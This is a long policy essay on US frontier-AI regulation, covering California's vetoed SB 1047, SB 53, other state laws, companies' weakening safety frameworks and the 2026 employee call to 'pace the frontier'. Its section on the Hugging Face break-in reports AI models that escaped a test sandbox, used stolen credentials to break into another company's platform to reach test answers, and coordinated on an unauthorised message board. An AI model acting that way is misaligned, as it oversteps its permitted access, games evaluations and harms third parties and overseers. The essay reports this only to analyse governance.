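In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which made the signers choose whether to support it. He presented the bill as a way to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. A company that adapted somebody else's covered model became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term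 also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain other causes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model committing serious crimes with little human supervision.

Before training a model, a company would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. SB 1047 would have required the protocol to explain how the company would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The company would have had to publish a redacted copy and follow the protocol. After training, it would have had to assess the model, and if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, it could not have released the model or used it for anything except training and evaluation. The company would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and,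 from 2026, get an outside audit every year.

Suppose a company spent $500 million on computing to train a model, and criminals used it to cause $600 million of damage to a power grid. To prove a violation, the attorney general would have had to show that the company had broken one of its duties, for example by testing carelessly, and not just that the attack had happened. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the computing cost ($50 million) for a first violation and 30% for later ones, plus damages.

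Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care could have compared its safety protocol with those of other developers. This would have given self-governance a role in the law, but weak protocols across the industry might have lowered the standard of care. The bill made the comparison relevant but not conclusive.

SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers who reported dangers to the attorney general, even if the company had broken no law.

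Wiener weakened the bill considerably as it moved through the legislature. Earlier versions required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, and exposed them to perjury charges if they certified this falsely. An amendment in August replaced the assurance with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use in negligence cases, and removed the perjury provision. It also dropped a planned regulatory agency, though it kept a nine-member board to approve changes to the computing thresholds. The attorney general could no longer seek the largest penalties unless a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

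### Scientists for and against the bill

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. They understood the technology about equally well, so differences in technical expertise do not explain why they disagreed about the bill.

Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047. In August 2024 they joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in a letter to California's leaders that called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They thought its demands were light compared with the danger, since companies would choose their own tests and safeguards. They added that the largest companies had already promised to do much of what it required.

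More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter in September endorsing the bill. They expected that the most powerful models would soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and thought companies could feasibly test for them. Many of them backed the bill even though their own employer opposed it. The signers were a small, self-selected part of a workforce of many thousands, so their letter is not evidence of what most employees wanted. But it shows that some people who would have had to comply, and who knew what compliance would involve, found the duties workable.

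LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill mainly because he did not believe in the danger. He called existential risk an illusion promoted by a few think tanks, and thought that making developers liable for a basic technology would end the open release of models. In the earlier inequality, he put p close to zero and C very high, so his position shows no preference gap, even if his estimates were wrong.

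Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning group, had long doubted the danger too, and once compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But he also argued that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the general technology, an objection to the bill that someone who did fear AI could accept. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and no law holds the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb.

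Regulating applications works well for ordinary harms, such as a biased hiring tool, where regulators can identify the application and its owner. It works less well against the harms that SB 1047 listed. A criminal who uses a model to design a weapon will not register the application, and if a model does something dangerous by itself during testing, there may be no application to regulate.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose ImageNet image collection helped start the deep learning boom, said in 2023 that she respected concern about existential risk but thought present harms were more urgent. A year later she argued in *Fortune* that SB 1047 was well meant but would have bad side effects. She wrote that it would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, discourage companies from sharing models that universities depend on, and do nothing about bias or deepfakes.

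Her objection to the shutdown duty seems mistaken, because the final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Her objection about sharing was stronger. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model for far less than $10 million, and the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care against that. A cautious lawyer might well have advised against releasing a model, which would have hurt academics even though no university was likely to spend $100 million training one.

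Several of the opponents had money at stake. Meta's strategy relied on open models, Ng ran an investment fund for AI start-ups, and a venture capital firm that had backed Li's company campaigned against the bill. Hinton, who supported the bill, had left Google in 2023. None of this makes anyone's argument wrong, and LeCun and Ng had held much the same views for years before the bill.

### The companies' positions

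The clearest gap between calling for regulation and supporting it was at OpenAI. Altman had signed the extinction statement, and in May 2023 he told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI nevertheless opposed SB 1047, which did not require licences. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should handle risks to national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving away would not exempt a company from it.

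Preferring federal law is reasonable in principle, since one national rule is easier to follow than fifty state ones. But Congress was not close to passing one, and in October 2026 it was still discussing drafts. Someone who prefers a federal law that does not exist to a state law that is about to pass comes close, in practice, to preferring self-governance.

OpenAI also came to rely more on competition with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes the company's March 2025 submission to the federal government, in which it warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri thinks such arguments fail even if the goal is to stay ahead of China, because the gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead shrinks that quickly, a country gains little by giving up safety to extend it. That is a good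 reply to the general argument for speed, but a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals may care a great deal about a lead of a few months.

Anthropic's position changed as the bill was amended. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It mainly worried that officials would prescribe safety practices before anyone knew which ones worked. It wanted companies to write their own plans and pay heavily if a bad plan led to a catastrophe. After Wiener accepted several of its proposals, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain.

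Anthropic's original proposal is weak against the risks that the signers of the 2023 statement had in mind. A fine deters a company only if the company and the courts would still exist after the catastrophe, and nobody could pay for the damage, as Johnson argued about physics experiments.

Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported it. Some staff at several leading companies disagreed with their management. Fearing AI's risks while opposing SB 1047 was more typical of OpenAI as an organisation than of AI scientists as a group. Among the best-known scientists, those who most feared a catastrophe generally wanted the law.

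### The veto of September 2024

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that Newsom vetoed it after "staunch resistance" from Silicon Valley.

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. Because it covered only the most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. It would also apply strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence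 about how AI systems were developing.

TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that the governor was criticising the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible, since a rule can miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless uses. Newsom also had a point that the bill could miss cheap but dangerous models. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold every year from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch. That is a reason to add a rule for small models, but a poor reason to have none for large ones, which were the most likely to develop new dangerous abilities first.

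### What passed instead

Newsom appointed a group of experts that included Li. In June 2025 she and two colleagues published its final report, which recommended more disclosure by companies, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting. Wiener used the group's work to write SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Li had opposed SB 1047 but helped shape SB 53, which suggests that she objected to that particular bill rather than to regulation in general.

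Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The new law required much less than the old bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main target | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it; it must meet a duty of reasonable care | Publish it and follow it; the company decides most of the content |
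| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the risks |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fines | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

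Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, a developer that had promised not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would break the law by releasing one, but probably not if it first rewrote the promise and explained why. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

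The law is still useful, because a company that abandons a promise has to do so publicly, and making a false statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation. Under SB 1047, however, a court could have decided that the promise itself was inadequate.

Late amendments also narrowed which whistleblowers qualify for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The strongest protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger outside her own work may not have them.

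New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Payper's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. SB 1047 would have required such audits from 2026.

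The sponsors of these three laws did not think them sufficient. On 3 September 2026, after reports that AI agents had hacked companies, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the laboratories to negotiate a common framework for slowing down, which outsiders could verify. The sponsors thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They still wanted stronger laws. Since even the sponsors of the country's strictest AI laws were asking for self-governance as a stopgap, a researcher who asked for it in 2026 was not necessarily trying to avoid regulation.

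### The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Many people who had campaigned for SB 1047 were furious about the kind of regulation the company was asking for.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Under both, outside evaluators would check companies' models for catastrophic risks. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators in Anthropic's version needed no licence and could certify themselves. The company under review could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the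 easiest audit at the lowest price. SB 1047 would also have let companies hire their own auditors, but those auditors would have had to follow a state agency's regulations. Anthropic's draft gave the Commerce Department, its proposed regulator, no power to set such standards.

The draft also made it hard for the government to block a model. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve more than $1 billion of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the company,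 its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed SB 1047, noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

The word "imminent" could matter more than the numerical thresholds. If evaluators thought a model had a 5% chance of escaping control within two years, the expected loss could be enormous, yet a judge might reasonably find that no harm was imminent. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the thresholds came from existing California law. But SB 53 uses those figures to define the risks a company must plan for and report on, and a threshold that is sensible for that purpose may be much too high for an emergency power.

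The third objection was that the draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, including much of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Here Anthropic was mostly following the main bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would override many of the same provisions. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Commerce could not tighten the rules either, so only a new act of Congress could have done so. Hashim did think the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of automated AI research.

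Cimino defended the high bar for blocking a model by saying that the power to halt one is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answers that some AI disasters could not be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

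Mowshowitz believes Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. Hashim similarly attributes the draft to a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. If they are right, Anthropic had a narrow preference gap, in that it accepted that the danger was real and wanted binding duties but did not trust officials with the strongest power. However, commercial interest would produce the same draft, and we cannot tell from the text which motive mattered more.

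Anthropic has sometimes favored more regulation than its competitors. In 2026 it disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

In early December Amodei answered the critics. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he admitted that the company should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that the part about state laws was too broad. He said Anthropic would support compulsory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow AI systems' improvement of their own successors, and rules that could delay or block a dangerous release. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. Apart from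 the waiting periods, most of this resembles what SB 1047 would have required. In 2024 Anthropic said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

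## AI companies' own safety rules and their staff's request for government help

AI companies had voluntarily promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any model they could not make safe while legislators were still arguing over what to require of them. The companies did much of the testing, but several later weakened their promises to hold back unsafe models, partly because they feared losing to rivals that had promised less. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to help solve that problem.

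### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models before release to find dangerous abilities, and to publish reports on each model's abilities and limits. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Nine more companies joined later. The original seven said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same ground.

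At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, setting thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. In effect, each company promised to impose a moratorium on itself under conditions that it would define and judge.

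### From a test to a decision

In 2025, for example, one threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the ability to give someone with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached the threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3.

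Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that May, Anthropic ran a trial in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the safety report published with the model, people who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. The increase was below the level at which Anthropic had said the added risk would become unacceptable, but close enough that the company decided it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

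The framework then required Anthropic to have safeguards that made the model hard to misuse and its weights hard to steal. The measures against misuse included filters that scan conversations and block help with weapons. The chief executive and another senior official decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They could have delayed the model, but they released it with the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

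This was a cautious decision, and no law required Anthropic to make it. However, about a week before the release, the company had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft of the model weights by some employees who already had access to the systems that handle them. The change may have been sensible, since such theft is very hard to prevent. But the company set the threshold, ran the test, interpreted the result and amended the standard while preparing to sell the product.

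### How well the companies kept their promises

Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance in a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to all 16 companies, using only what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

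A company that scored zero could still have excellent security for its weights and not have disclosed it, so the study measures disclosure better than it measures conduct. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing is protecting its weights, and the companies had made these promises to reassure outsiders.

In another 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the quality of 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

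The standard is demanding for a young industry with few past accidents to learn from. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 52%, so even the highest-scoring company could have improved its framework considerably without inventing anything new.

Some companies clearly failed to keep promises or meet deadlines. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than humans. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team responsible never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of the pledge. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and 60 British parliamentarians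 accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

### Exceptions for rivals

The three leading companies also changed what they had promised.

| | Earlier promise | Later change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if a model's abilities outrun the company's safeguards | 2024: may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones. February 2026: dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others do |
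| OpenAI | 2023: release no model whose risk remains "high" after safeguards | April 2025: may release a model with "high" capability if its safeguards are sufficient, and may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: test models for critical capabilities and respond with stronger safeguards | February 2025: whether it adopts some safeguards may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |

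The exceptions came with conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its rules, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the danger. Anthropic said it would press the US government to regulate.

The companies had a serious argument for relaxing their safety rules if a rival already had. Once one company has released a model that can help people make a biological weapon, a second such model adds much less danger. But every company can make this argument, and one that expects its rivals to relax their rules has a reason to prepare to relax its own first. Joliot reasoned similarly in 1939, when he refused to withhold his results on fission unless every laboratory did.

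Anthropic went furthest in loosening its safety rules in 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind the company unilaterally while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy commits Anthropic to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In return, the company promised regular reports on the risks of its models, with some outside review. Readers may learn more about the danger from these reports, but they have less assurance than before that the company will stop.

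States have begun to make companies' safety frameworks binding, as California did with SB 53. This gives companies another reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their commitments.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system. They found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face. They had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

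Hugging Face caught the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

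OpenAI's framework has a "critical" level of danger, at which the company has pledged to halt development until it has better controls. For hacking, a model reaches this level roughly when it can attack well-defended targets without human help. Several outside experts told Fortune that the models might have reached it, but OpenAI did not confirm this. Nobody else had the authority to decide, so the pledge depended on OpenAI making a judgement it had strong reasons to avoid.

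Sam Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to stop training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

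These pauses were real sacrifices in a very competitive industry, and they show that a company can stop on its own for a week or two. But they came after the failures they were meant to prevent, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them.

In November OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually look for ways out. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must make a written, evidence-based case that a model is safe, and reviewers must approve that case before the model moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release. Covering internal use is an important improvement, since OpenAI never meant to sell the unreleased system in the July attack.

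In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause that research, but they did not announce a pause in their statement.

### Letting outsiders in

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that all frontier AI companies should treat the break-in as if it had happened at their own. He proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): outside evaluators working within each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

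In October, Anthropic began working with independent evaluators by giving six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove some confidential information from what METR publishes, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

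The limits of this became clear on 5 November, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That speedup is one of the main things a government would need to know about before deciding whether to slow the field down. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its general conclusions and disclose the cuts, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

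A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) answered "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, that its people are too close to the companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them.

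METR has been willing to criticise, which weakens the charge about closeness. In October it called Anthropic's case that its models were not dangerously misaligned "far from adequate", although it agreed that the risk was probably low. The point about authority is much harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

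In November OpenAI made similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

### What the staff asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of two short paragraphs and a request. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

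The signers began by saying that AI could greatly improve the future but might not. They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, they said, but there is "a real risk" that AI's abilities would grow faster than people could understand or control them. Society may therefore "need the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers, improve security and strengthen oversight. Yet every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole.

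So the signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down now. Some news reports missed this, including ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which said the signers were urging the government to slow AI's progress.

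The signers also did not ask for a particular law. They named no agency, penalty or threshold, and the tools they wanted could serve a treaty, a statute or a voluntary agreement between companies. A way to verify how a company uses its computers, for example, would help with all three. This vagueness avoided the dispute over fixed limits that had divided the researchers interviewed in 2025. The statement is therefore good evidence that these employees thought self-governance was insufficient, but weaker evidence that they wanted regulation.

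akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved the list of signers as it stood that evening. It had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous: 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The signers included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said that the world might one day need to pace AI's advance, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

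Most employees did not sign the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff signed. Support could be much higher, because some people who agreed may not have heard about the letter in time or may have preferred not to sign. The signers included an unusually large share of the most senior researchers.

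They also disagreed with each other about what should come next, as their published comments make plain.

- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted "binding regulatory oversight" immediately, because she thought the risks too serious to leave to voluntary commitments.
- John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.
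- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", since he was wary of how any government might use such powerful technology.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI could easily do more harm than good, and signed because he would rather have a careful plan than a panicked one.
- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

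Surraco and Schulman signed the same request but have opposite preferences about who should act first. Counting signatures therefore measures the preference gap no better than a survey question about "regulation" does.

### Why no company wants to slow down alone

As Axios pointed out, the signers' argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

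Suppose, using invented numbers, that two AI companies compete for a market worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each gets 50. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys the whole market is 10% if both slow down, 30% if only one does and 50% if both race. Each company's expected value is its share of the market multiplied by the chance of avoiding the catastrophe, so racing alone is worth 80 × 0.7 = 56.

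| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A slows down** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 14, B gets 56 |
| **A races** | A gets 56, B gets 14 | A gets 25, B gets 25 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (56 instead of 45) or races (25 instead of 14). The same is true for B, so both race and get 25 each, less than the 45 each would get if both slowed down.

An enforceable agreement would solve the problem. In this example, a penalty of more than 11 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other company did. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the penalty would have to be more than 22. Because worse detection requires harsher penalties, the signers wanted technical tools as well as political ones.

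The companies also need the government's permission to coordinate, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. An agreement to improve products more slowly could easily break that law. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver in September so that rivals could coordinate on safety. Companies may therefore need a change in the law even to govern themselves.

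But the table counts only the business lost in a catastrophe. Suppose each company also cares about the harm to everyone else, and call that loss D. A company that slows down alone loses 11 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, so slowing down is worthwhile if D is more than 55. That is slightly more than half of the market, and anyone who seriously fears human extinction should put D far higher.

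So the companies' argument also depends on the belief that one company's restraint would hardly reduce the danger. If one company slowing down alone cut the risk only from 50% to 48%, D would have to be more than 730 to justify slowing down while the rival races. The belief is plausible when there are half a dozen strong competitors, some of them in China, but less so for a company that is well ahead, because its rivals would have less reason to hurry if it slowed down.

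### Doubts about the statement

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected on the day the statement came out: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) quotes him and the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also told worried companies in September that they could stop without being forced, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026).

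Sinofsky's point is strongest against the executives who signed, because they set their companies' pace. An engineer who signed cannot stop Anthropic or OpenAI, and if she resigned, somebody else would probably do her job. The signatories partly answered Catalini's question by requesting an international effort. Dylan Moore of OpenAI, for one, wrote that the United States should not slow down while its competitors advance. But nobody has yet shown that one government could reliably check what another was training.

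Other critics suspected that the large companies wanted to protect themselves from smaller ones. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted in June, when the two companies first called for a way to coordinate a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. A company in the lead would gain if every company had to keep its present position.

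This is a good reason not to let the leaders write the rules, but it is a weaker explanation of the statement, because people at companies that were behind, such as Meta and Thinking Machines, also signed it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the opposite side on the same day, complaining that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Investors who expect very rapid growth would probably not welcome a real slowdown either.

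Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it, was glad the statement existed but thought it much too mild. He objected that an engineer who feared a bridge would collapse would not begin by praising the commutes it could make possible. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" let readers imagine today's hacking incidents when the signers had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it, because many of the signers would not have signed a demand to "stop".

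Mowshowitz is probably right about the signatures, but the drawback was that politicians could agree with the statement without doing anything in particular. When Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for a slower pace in September, President Trump replied that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that people were "bringing up things that won't happen".

On 29 September the White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to make the accord binding. The employees had asked for government help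 because their companies could not restrain themselves alone, but the government's main response that autumn still relied on voluntary restraint.

### A shared limit and how to measure it

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, than give up human control.

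To do this, companies would need a common measure of their models' ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower the number. Any company can calculate it with little computing, and it tends to fall as developers train larger models on more text. An agreement might forbid companies from going below a certain perplexity until they had proved that their safeguards worked.

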